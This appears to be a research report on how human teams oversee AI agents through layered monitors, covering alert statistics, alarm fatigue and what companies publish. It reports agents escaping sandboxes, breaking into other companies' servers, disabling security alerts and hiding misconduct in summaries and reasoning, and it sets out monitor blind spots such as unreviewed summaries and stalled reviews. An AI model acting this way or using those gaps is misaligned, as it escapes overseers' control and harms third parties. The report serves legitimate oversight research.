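# How human oversight teams perform when AI monitors give incomplete or noisy reports

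## What oversight teams do and how reports reach them

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that works through a task on its own. It reads files, runs commands, writes code and uses other software, often for long stretches without anyone watching. Some companies that run agents also run a monitor, a second system that examines the agents' activity and flags whatever looks suspicious. The oversight team is the group of people who receive these flags. They investigate whether a flag points to a real problem and, if it does, decide whether to stop the agent. They can also pass the flag to someone more senior.

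In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for it. Because oversight is deliberate, having a capable person present isn't enough. Somebody has to hold the role, train for it and have time to do it. An overseer also needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. If an organisation makes people responsible for oversight without giving them that control, it only appears to have oversight.

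An alert here is a single flag raised for human attention. A report is whatever information the team has for making a judgment, which may be the alert alone, a summary, a transcript of the agent's work, or a log from another machine.

### One alert, from the agent to the decision

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address, to get out of an environment built to be cut off from the internet. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that OpenAI's monitors caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on its most advanced models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring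 after agents breach restricted environments*.

Software did nearly all the work in the minutes before that person looked. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, divides the software into four layers, with human responders behind them. (Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer intends, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or gaming a test.) The early layers use little computing power and the later ones use more, so each layer reduces the amount of material the next has to check.

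The first stage uses activation probes. A language model's activations are the long lists of numbers it computes with, and a probe is a small classifier that detects patterns in them that may accompany concerning behaviour. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that causes many false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes classify as harmless to the next stage, in case they consistently miss some kinds of concerning behaviour.

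If the probes never react to some new kind of misbehaviour, each instance still has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the next layer through that sample. The chance that at least one of *n* separate instances gets there is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 50% at 14 instances and 90% at 45. Sampling is therefore a decent way to discover a blind spot when the misbehaviour recurs, but it would probably miss an agent that does something terrible only once.

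A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Reinforcement learning runs of frontier models and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. NDTV Profit reports that in these two cases the reviewer model runs at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

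If the reviewer model flags something, an investigating agent examines it. The agent can read the suspect agent's full transcripts, look up what an evaluation was for, run code in an isolated environment and work out the order of events. OpenAI runs two versions of this agent. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as an escape or an unauthorised login. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers would want to study even if there is no emergency.

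Sensitive work gets a final check against evidence from outside the conversation: network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents. This check is important because a transcript includes the agent's own words along with its actions, while a network log shows that a connection took place whatever the agent wrote about it. The security investigator then uses all the evidence to decide whether to alert a human.

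A person sees nothing until this point. For high-priority security alerts, OpenAI's security and training staff usually get an urgent call, known as a page, within 15 minutes of the first alert, according to NDTV Profit. The responder first does triage, quickly sorting alerts into those to close and those to investigate. Investigation means going through the evidence and examining the affected systems. It may lead to escalation, which is passing the case to people with more expertise or authority. Finally, somebody decides whether the activity continues. Decision rights establish who may pause, stop or restart an activity.

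These decisions take different amounts of time. Containing an escape takes minutes. Deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a training run takes longer, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using flags that build up over the run to make that decision. The safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use inside the company, and then to outside customers, are slower still. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) places an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board above those reviews, and either may become involved.

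In this layered design, human responders can correct false alarms that reach them, but they cannot correct cases that software wrongly dropped at an earlier layer, because they never see those cases.

When OpenAI's monitors flag an outside customer's agent, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, where the product supports it. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security staff. In those cases the oversight team, if there is one, works for the customer. OpenAI's own human reviewers do not routinely receive these cases.

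### Review in real time and after the fact

Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" to mean halting, modifying or overriding a single output before it does harm. Their example is a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on a patient. In review after the fact, people read a record of what the agent has already done. They can't prevent that act, but they can still limit the damage and change the system so that it doesn't happen again.

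OpenAI mostly monitors its training runs after the fact, with a short delay. It calls this monitoring asynchronous because training continues during investigations. This is partly for speed, since waiting for every investigation would make training very slow. OpenAI also worries that a model that earns less reward when its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning but continue it, and says it has observed agents doing this. So when a training sample triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training.

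Whether after-the-fact review comes soon enough depends on how fast the harm happens. An eighteen-minute delay is short when an intruder needs a day to get from the first breach to anything valuable, but review after that delay is too late to prevent the loss if the agent deletes a database with its first command.

Some critical alerts already pause the affected work automatically while people investigate, which prevents the agent's next action but not the one that set off the alert. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Without a pause, the agent keeps running when nobody responds to an alert, but the new safeguard would stop it.

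### Noisy reports and partial reports

Reports can fail a team in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ too.

A noisy report comes from a monitor that examined the activity and judged it wrongly. The error is either a false alarm or a miss, which is a real problem that raises no alert. It is also a miss when a reviewer passes a real problem as harmless. Making a monitor more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, which take up the time of the people who answer them, especially where real problems are rare.

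Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from paging responders around the clock for all of its work. Only frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Pages for other activity go out during working hours, and pages for internal Codex use are turned off.

A partial report lacks information the team needs to make a judgment. The simplest case is when no monitor examined the activity at all. The July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, began in evaluations where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks that summer testing the version of OpenAI's internal monitoring in use until 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor did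 not cover when an agent compresses its earlier work into a summary. They also found that the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to act.

This was a pilot exercise, and OpenAI could censor what it considered confidential. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, but the testers did not assess the later version. That version reviews the summaries, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which should make stalling much harder.

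Context can also be missing from activity that a monitor did examine. Agents that run out of room for text on long tasks write themselves a summary and continue from it, and some of these summaries contain instructions to conceal things. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an agent that noticed some sources' versions did not match their labels and told its continuation not to mention the discrepancy. OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

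Those are the cases where the agent wrote the concealment down. A summary that left the discrepancy out would be much harder to spot, and the reviewer model would struggle to spot it because it works from the same context the agent had. The investigating agent can read the whole history, but it starts only after the reviewer model flags something.

Agents can interfere with the alerts themselves, even without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after its user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications as well.

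Some incidents also come to light late. Mediafax reports that, of two incidents OpenAI disclosed together, one took place on 15 May 2026 and came to light ten days later, and the other took place on 18 July and came to light 22 days later, on 9 August. OpenAI warns that these are individual cases and don't indicate how often such incidents happen. Still, they show that the 15-minute figure for high-priority alerts does not apply to everything the company eventually finds.

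A miss and a gap in coverage look the same to the person on duty, because no alert appears in either case. A team that responds to both by making the monitor more sensitive can reduce misses, but it still will not detect activity that the monitor never receives.

### Routines and how they degrade

Triage, escalation and shift handover are organisational routines, which Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland (2003) define in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* as repetitive, recognisable patterns of interdependent actions that several people carry out. The ostensive aspect of a routine is how people describe or understand it, whether through a written procedure or just a shared sense of what usually happens. The performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular day.

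The description of a routine may be a written procedure that requires the responder to open every critical alert, compare the transcript with the network log, and either close the case with a reason or escalate it. In the performance, a tired engineer may read the first lines of a summary, recognise a familiar sort of false alarm and close the case. A manager who consulted only the procedure would think all was well. Feldman and Pentland also argue that the description and the performance influence each other. People use the description to guide what they do, and what they do repeatedly eventually becomes their idea of the routine, so a shortcut that begins on one bad night can become the normal way of working.

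A routine degrades when the way people carry it out moves away from its purpose. They may do it more slowly, so that alerts wait in a queue. They may skip it, or do only part of it, checking the transcript but not the logs. Degradation is hardest to detect when people go through every step without fulfilling its purpose, as when a second reviewer signs off on a case because the first one did. Such a case would still be counted as a completed review.

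Some changes are deliberate choices rather than degradation. OpenAI openly chose to limit paging hours because of false alarms, and whether that was a good decision depends on what happens at night.

### What counts as evidence

Few studies have observed AI oversight teams at work. Gaube and colleagues call the field emerging and write that the conditions for effective oversight are "yet to be understood". Companies' publications help explain how the systems are designed, but they are mostly self-reported and cover the software far better than the people. Even the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found, as Diario TI lists them, concern which activity the monitor examined, not how well responders judge alerts.

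Most of the evidence on the human side therefore comes from cockpits, control rooms, hospitals, and the security teams that watch company networks. Decades of research on people and automation, much of it from aviation and nuclear power, deal with situations like those of an AI oversight team, where serious events are rare, alarms are imperfect, and several people share responsibility but each see only part of what is happening.

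The differences are large too. Gaube and colleagues point out that current AI systems are opaque, can act on their own over many steps, and can change in performance over time. An agent can also do in minutes what would take a person much longer, so response habits suited to a slowly developing fault in a power plant may be too slow. Agents also write some of the material people use to judge them. A faulty pressure gauge can mislead an operator, but an agent can also write an explanation of its actions or ask other agents not to report them. Network security is a closer comparison on this point, because intruders also hide evidence of what they did.

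How well a finding from another field applies to AI oversight therefore depends on what causes it. If nurses stop responding to an alarm because it is nearly always false, they are reacting to an unreliable signal, and there is little reason to expect engineers to react differently. How many minutes a crew needs to diagnose a fault, or how far it can trust a written handover, depends much more on the system being supervised, so findings about these deserve less weight when that system is an AI agent.

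## What a noisy alert tells a team

An alarm that is often wrong still carries some information, and signal detection theory is the standard way to work out how much. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page, introduces it through the radar operators of the Second World War, who watched a screen for brief spots of light. Some spots were aircraft and some were noise. An operator who reported every faint spot would catch nearly all the aircraft but raise a lot of false alarms, while one who waited for bright spots would raise few false alarms but miss some aircraft.

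### Sensitivity and the alert threshold

Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score and raise an alert if the score passes a set threshold. Harmful transcripts tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so almost any threshold will let some harmful transcripts through and flag some harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a monitor whose scores separate the two groups better. Signal detection theory calls this separation sensitivity, a narrower meaning than the everyday one, in which a "more sensitive" alarm is one that goes off more easily.

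The detection rate is the share of real problems that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that do. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33, or about 3.6. If its owner lowers the threshold until it detects 99% of problems, the false-alarm rate rises to 10% and d′ stays the same.

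Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, measured the trade-off between false alarms and detection in a monitor that watches agents operating a desktop computer for signs that a task is failing. Raising the limit on false alarms from 10% to 20% of successful tasks increased detection from 41% to 56%.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) write in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that a major advantage of standard signal detection theory is that it measures accuracy separately from bias, the tendency to say yes or no. The same measures also work for a person, a machine or both together. However, the standard theory requires every event to be either signal or noise. An agent that deletes a file it arguably had permission to delete doesn't fit either category well, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an alert about the deletion was false.

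A detection rate alone can't show whether a monitor is good at telling attacks from harmless actions or just quick to raise alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR result in which monitors that could read an agent's reasoning caught 80% of attacks on average, up from 52%. These monitors probably were better at telling the two apart, since they had more information, but confirming that would also require their false-alarm rates.

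Anthropic reported detection and flagging rates in an April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, after replacing a monitor that gave an immediate verdict with one that reasoned in writing first. On an internal test set, detection rose from 81% to 87%, while the share of ordinary traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so that share approximates the false-alarm rate, and d′ is about 3.6 before the change and 3.5 after. On that test, Anthropic might have done as well by lowering the old monitor's threshold. On another test, of 69 transcripts in which the model had succeeded at a hidden side task, detection rose from 70% to 93% and d′ from 3.3 to 3.8, which is a real improvement. These comparisons are rough because the two versions ran on traffic from different periods.

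A monitor's sensitivity can also fail in a way that changing the alert threshold won't fix. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on artificially augmented transcripts of a bank-transfer task. Once the transcripts passed 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than harmful ones, so an alert was, if anything, slight evidence that nothing was wrong. Anthropic's newer monitor also did worse on longer transcripts. It flagged 87% of a small set of hard cases, 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came first, and 32% when another 200,000 followed. Anthropic considers the last condition less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times over a single transcript.

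### Why most alerts are false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day, and 10 of them contain a real problem. If the monitor detects 90% of real problems and flags 1% of harmless transcripts, the team receives 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day.

The general formula for positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real problems, is

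PPV = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In the example it comes to 0.9%. This doesn't make the alerts worthless. Before the alert, the chance that a given transcript contained a problem was 1 in 10,000, and afterwards it is about 1 in 112. A transcript that raised no alert has a chance of about 1 in 99,000. The monitor has moved the odds a long way, but they started so low that the person opening the alert should still expect to find nothing.

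Better detection would hardly change this. A monitor that caught all 10 problems with the same false-alarm rate would still have a positive predictive value of 1%. For half of its alerts to be real, a monitor that catches 90% of problems could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless transcripts.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but real ones can be lower. Anthropic's incident assessment describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations, which found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, or one for every 47,000 transcripts. Lesser misbehaviour is presumably much more common, so the base rate depends heavily on what a company counts as a problem.

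For the same reason, a positive predictive value measured in one setting is a poor guide to the value in another. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built caught 42% of failed tasks and raised an alarm on 6.6% of successful ones. Failures were common in their test (71 of 361 tasks), so at those rates about 30 of every 49 alarms would be correct. If only 1 task in 10,000 failed, about 4 of every 6,600 alarms would be correct at the same rates.

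### What a second filter gains and loses

Companies deal with false alarms partly by adding another filter before a person sees any alerts. Suppose a second filter keeps 90% of the true alerts in the example and 2% of the false ones. About 8 of the 9 true alerts get through, along with 20 of the 1,000 false ones. The team now reads 28 alerts a day instead of 1,009, and more than a quarter of them are real.

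The filter also discards about one real problem a day, which lowers overall detection from 90% to 81%. This is still much better than raising the monitor's threshold until detection falls to 81%, which would leave over 300 false alarms a day instead of 20. The filter does better because it adds something the monitor didn't have, such as a longer look at the transcript or a check against network logs. If it only repeated the monitor's judgment, it would keep most of the same false alarms.

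Anthropic's April update describes a second stage that removes 95% of what one of its monitors flags. To test it, staff added five transcripts to a day's traffic, all from an internal exercise in which people had imitated a misbehaving agent. The second stage kept four of the five, but with so small a sample, the true share it would keep could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. In real use, the monitor flagged two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the second stage focuses on a few high-risk kinds of behaviour.

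### Choosing a threshold for the whole system

The best threshold depends on how common real problems are and on how much each error costs. If the aim is the lowest total cost, the monitor should raise an alert when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the transcript's score is if the transcript is harmful than if it is harmless. The threshold is higher when problems are rare and lower when misses are more serious.

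In the running example, 90% detection with a 1% false-alarm rate is the best setting if a miss is about 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm. If that ratio stayed the same but there were ten times as many real problems, the best threshold would be lower, giving 97% detection and a 4.6% false-alarm rate. If there were a tenth as many, the best threshold would be higher, giving 74% detection and a 0.15% false-alarm rate. A threshold that suits a risky training run is therefore unlikely to suit routine office work, even if the monitor is equally sensitive in both.

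This calculation treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but it varies when people have to read the alerts. On a quiet day a false alarm wastes a few minutes, while on a busy day it can keep the team from reviewing a real problem. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to analyse automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automated monitor alerts a human operator who then makes a judgment. They treated the monitor and the operator as one system. An alert threshold that looks best when the monitor is assessed alone can make the combined system perform worse.

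Suppose the team in the example can read 300 alerts a day, picks them at random and recognises every real problem among those it reads. The table shows the same monitor (d′ = 3.6) at four thresholds.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Real problems among them | Real problems the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.015% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.28% | 292 | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 2.7 |
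| 99% | 10% | 10,009 | 9.9 | 0.3 |

The team finds the most problems when the monitor detects 80% of them. At that rate, the team has just enough time each day to review every alert. When the monitor detects 99% of problems, the team finds almost none. The team finds more problems with a monitor that detects half of them than with one that detects 90% or 99%.

Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would recover most of the loss, since the top 300 of 1,009 alerts are roughly the ones a higher threshold would have produced. This only works if harmful transcripts score higher, and they did not in the long transcripts that Yang and colleagues tested. The table also overstates how well the team would do, because it ignores the queue of unread alerts and assumes that people read the three-hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first.

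*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts its monitors flag each week. Software has to filter out about 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts, so the way it selects them affects what people see far more than the original threshold does.

### The chance that someone acts in time

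A real problem has to get through several steps before anybody stops it. The overall chance is a product:

coverage × monitor detection × survival through the filters × recognition by the reviewer × timely escalation

Each factor is conditional on the step before. Monitor detection is the share of covered problems that the monitor flags, recognition is the share of surviving problems that the reviewer identifies as real, and so on. If the factors are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, their product is 0.36, so the organisation acts in time on only about a third of real problems even though each step succeeds at least 70% of the time.

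A perfect monitor would raise the total from 36% to only 45%. Better reviewing that raised recognition from 70% to 90% would bring it to 47%. The factors affect one another. If the company lowers the threshold so that detection rises to 90%, but the extra alerts cut recognition to 60% and timely escalation to 70%, the total falls to 31%.

The conditions matter because some problems are harder to see than others at every step. Suppose that half of all problems are blatant and half are subtle. The monitor detects all the blatant problems and 60% of the subtle ones. Of the problems it reports, reviewers recognise 90% of the blatant ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Multiplying the average rates, 80% and 70%, suggests that the team catches 56% of problems, but it actually catches 60%, because the cases that reach reviewers are disproportionately blatant. Averages from separate tests can therefore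 give the wrong total even if every test is sound. The total also does not show that only 30% of subtle problems are both detected and recognised, and these problems may matter most.

As with OpenAI's random sample, repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once, and with a 36% chance of a timely response to each attempt, three independent attempts would give a 74% chance of at least one. But attempts that share a blind spot aren't independent. An agent working entirely in an unmonitored setting can try any number of times without raising an alert.

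Anthropic staff later found that their scan of 141,000 transcripts had left out another set, from agents with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in.

### Which of these figures companies publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot tell from what companies publish how effective this after-the-fact monitoring is overall. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about monitoring their internal agents this way. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the sort of harmful action a misaligned agent might take.

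Published figures on monitoring coverage are partial. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic goes unmonitored, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, high coverage of one category can leave large gaps elsewhere, such as the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's April update lists sampling rates for different kinds of traffic, from 100% for the most common agent tools to 0.2% for some other uses. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an expansion of coverage to "most other forms" of internal agent use. GovAI recommends reporting a figure for each type of deployment, which would show readers where the gaps are.

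Monitor detection is the best documented step, but no single number summarises it. In Anthropic's April tests, the newer monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour in one set, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy METR's tester had found. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

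GovAI also finds that Anthropic does not report how often synthetic attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. The four-in-five result is a small exception, but it covers the filters behind only one of Anthropic's two monitors. The company also says it regularly changes those filters without checking how many real problems the new version discards.

Neither company has published a figure for reviewer recognition. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the people who read the alerts, and they note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The 0.7 in the worked example is therefore a guess, and nobody outside these companies can say whether it is too high or too low.

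Anthropic says that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. OpenAI gives times for particular incidents. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the September DNS escape, OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after a person began reviewing the case. GovAI asks companies to publish the lag between an attack and its detection, but measuring the last factor in the chain also requires a deadline for each kind of harm and the share of cases that met it.

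Misses in real traffic are hard to count because they produce no alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review a sample of unflagged cases and, if they sample some kinds more heavily, weight the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose a team reads 500 of one day's 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and finds one problem, then reads 500 of the other 98,000 and finds none. Treating all 1,000 transcripts read as one random sample would suggest about 99 misses that day, but correct weighting gives 2. Even that estimate is shaky, because 500 clean transcripts reveal very little about 98,000.

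Planted test cases avoid the problem of rarity, because the tester knows how many there are. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. This would measure most of the oversight chain at once. Such tests probably overstate performance if reviewers suspect they are being tested, and GovAI warns that synthetic attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones. Tests with more cases also give more precise estimates. If the true rate were 36%, a test with 100 cases would usually come within about nine percentage points of it, while a test with five could easily give anything from 0% to 60%.

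## How individual reviewers respond to false alarms, missed events and time pressure

A monitor's errors change how people treat its alerts. After opening hundreds of false alarms, a reviewer may take longer over the next alert or leave it unopened. Reviewers who have found the monitor dependable may stop checking activity it didn't flag.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance in papers from 2001 and 2004. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is assuming all is well when none does. Someone who ignores every alert and never checks for problems unprompted has no compliance and complete reliance.

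If people followed the statistics, their compliance with alerts would depend on the share of alerts that are real (the positive predictive value), and their reliance on silence would depend on how often it hides a real problem. In the earlier example of 100,000 transcripts a day, about 1 alert in 112 was real, while only about 1 in 99,000 unflagged transcripts contained a problem. More false alarms would make people less willing to act on alerts but give them no reason to distrust silence. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested whether the two responses are independent in practice in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and other experiments suggest that they aren't.

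### How false alarms affect both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. One group worked without help, and the other three had an automated aid that spoke aloud when it detected a failure.

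One group's aid was perfect. Another group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised false alarms on 32 of the 40 harmless trials. The last group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

Students with the perfect aid responded to true alarms in 0.41 seconds on average. Students with the aid that caught every failure but also gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took to notice the same failures. They were also worse than unaided students at telling failures from normal readings (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03).

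These students still acted on 93% of true alarms, so the cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms weaken people's response, mostly made them slower to respond. They had probably started to check the gauge before agreeing with the aid, but they still went along with about a third of the false alarms.

Their reliance on the aid fell too, although it never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until it gave an alarm. Their tracking error before any alarm was 243, compared with averages between about 100 and 130 for students with a perfect aid or no aid, which suggests that the students with false alarms kept looking at the gauge anyway. Students whose aid missed failures also tracked worse, with an error of 182, but their compliance did not suffer, and they responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

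Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole device without distinguishing false alarms from misses. They point out that the false-alarm group heard far more alarms than anyone else, so the interruptions themselves may have disrupted the tracking. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In some other experiments, misses have also reduced compliance a little.

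The experiment's conditions were easier than those an AI oversight team faces. More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true, the evidence was a single gauge, and the students learned after each trial whether they had been right. A reviewer may need half an hour with a transcript and never learn whether their judgment was correct. The direction of the effect probably carries over, but the size of the delay can't be used to predict how long an engineer would take. Lower reliance on the monitor also has a benefit in oversight that it didn't have in the experiment, because people who look at unflagged activity can find what the monitor missed.

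### Answering alarms as often as they are true

People who can't check an alarm have to decide how often to answer it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. If they expected 75% of alarms to be true, they answered about 75%. The other 10% or so answered all alarms or none.

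Probability matching means answering alarms at the same rate as they turn out to be true. It sounds reasonable but is usually less accurate than the better of the two extreme strategies, answering every alarm or answering none. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time, because they correctly answer 56.25% of all alarms (0.75 × 0.75) and correctly ignore 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25).

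The loss is much larger when true alarms are rare and misses are very harmful. If 1 alert in 112 is real, opening an alert is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 112 times as bad as the effort of opening one. When the alerts all look alike, the same choice is best for each, so a reviewer should open all of them or none. A reviewer who matched would open 1 alert in 112, or about 9 of the day's 1,009, and would find a real problem roughly once every 12 days, even though 9 real problems arrive each day.

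Ellerby and Tunney describe a similar habit in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, where people choose between options that sometimes pay out. People spread their choices even when this reduces their total reward, and earlier research suggests that they do it by instinct. Still, responding to only some alerts can be reasonable. A reviewer who opens only the alerts that look most serious is using extra information, and a team with time for 300 alerts has to leave the rest. Occasionally checking a usually worthless alert also shows whether the monitor has improved.

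### The cry-wolf effect at work

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which patients' monitors raised 5,070 alarms. In intensive care, 87% of the clinical alarms needed no action, and on the ordinary ward 99% needed none. The more alarms that needed no action a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

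This is better evidence than a survey of how tired nurses feel, because the researchers timed actual responses. But it isn't an experiment, and a nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may be slow to respond because that patient takes up a lot of time, even if the nurse trusts the monitor. Some delay may also be sensible if the nurse can see from across the room that the child is fine.

Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intruders, are a closer comparison because their analysts also read software alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 people across seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is an estimate from one lead analyst, who added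 that the team still had to look at every alarm.

Much of that 99% consisted of what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One team's customer sold a product called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analyst thought the rule was poor but couldn't turn it off.

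An AI agent that deletes files with its user's permission would produce the same kind of alert. To prevent this, the monitor needs information about what the user allowed. Closer analysis of the deletion won't help, because the monitor has already identified it correctly. Analysts described the same need for context. One team spent time investigating a surge of strange network traffic from a new security tool that nobody had told them about.

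The interviews are weaker evidence about whether false alarms change behaviour, because Alahmadi and colleagues collected opinions and did not time or score any responses. They cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, but nobody there acted. Distrust of alarms is a plausible explanation but not an established one. Some interviewees described the opposite pressure, saying that analysts who monitor networks for outside customers pass on too many alarms because they fear fines or looking incompetent if they hold back a real one. Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that staff in security operations centres did not consider false positives a significant problem.

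When too few alerts are worth reading, analysts write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, and rely too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign, according to the research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). A suppression rule is worse in one respect than one analyst losing patience, because it applies to every later shift and keeps working after the analyst who wrote it has forgotten it. If an attacker's or an agent's activity falls into a suppressed class, no alert about it will reach a person.

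Ndichu and colleagues also cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. But few of the 87 core studies they reviewed tested anything in working centres. Researchers have studied software that sorts alerts much more than they have studied how well analysts judge them.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) shows alarms to analysts and records both what they decide and how they explain it. When nearly every alarm is false, a person who closes all of them without reading will be right nearly every time. The share of real attacks that analysts recognise is therefore a better guide to AI oversight than their overall score for correct decisions. Their explanations are also worth recording, because a colleague who takes over a case often has only the written reason to work from.

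### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities whose controllers handle aircraft between airports. The tracks show whether an aircraft changed course after an alert and how quickly.

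Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones, no slower to respond to them, and no more likely to let aircraft get too close. In many cases they had acted before the alert sounded.

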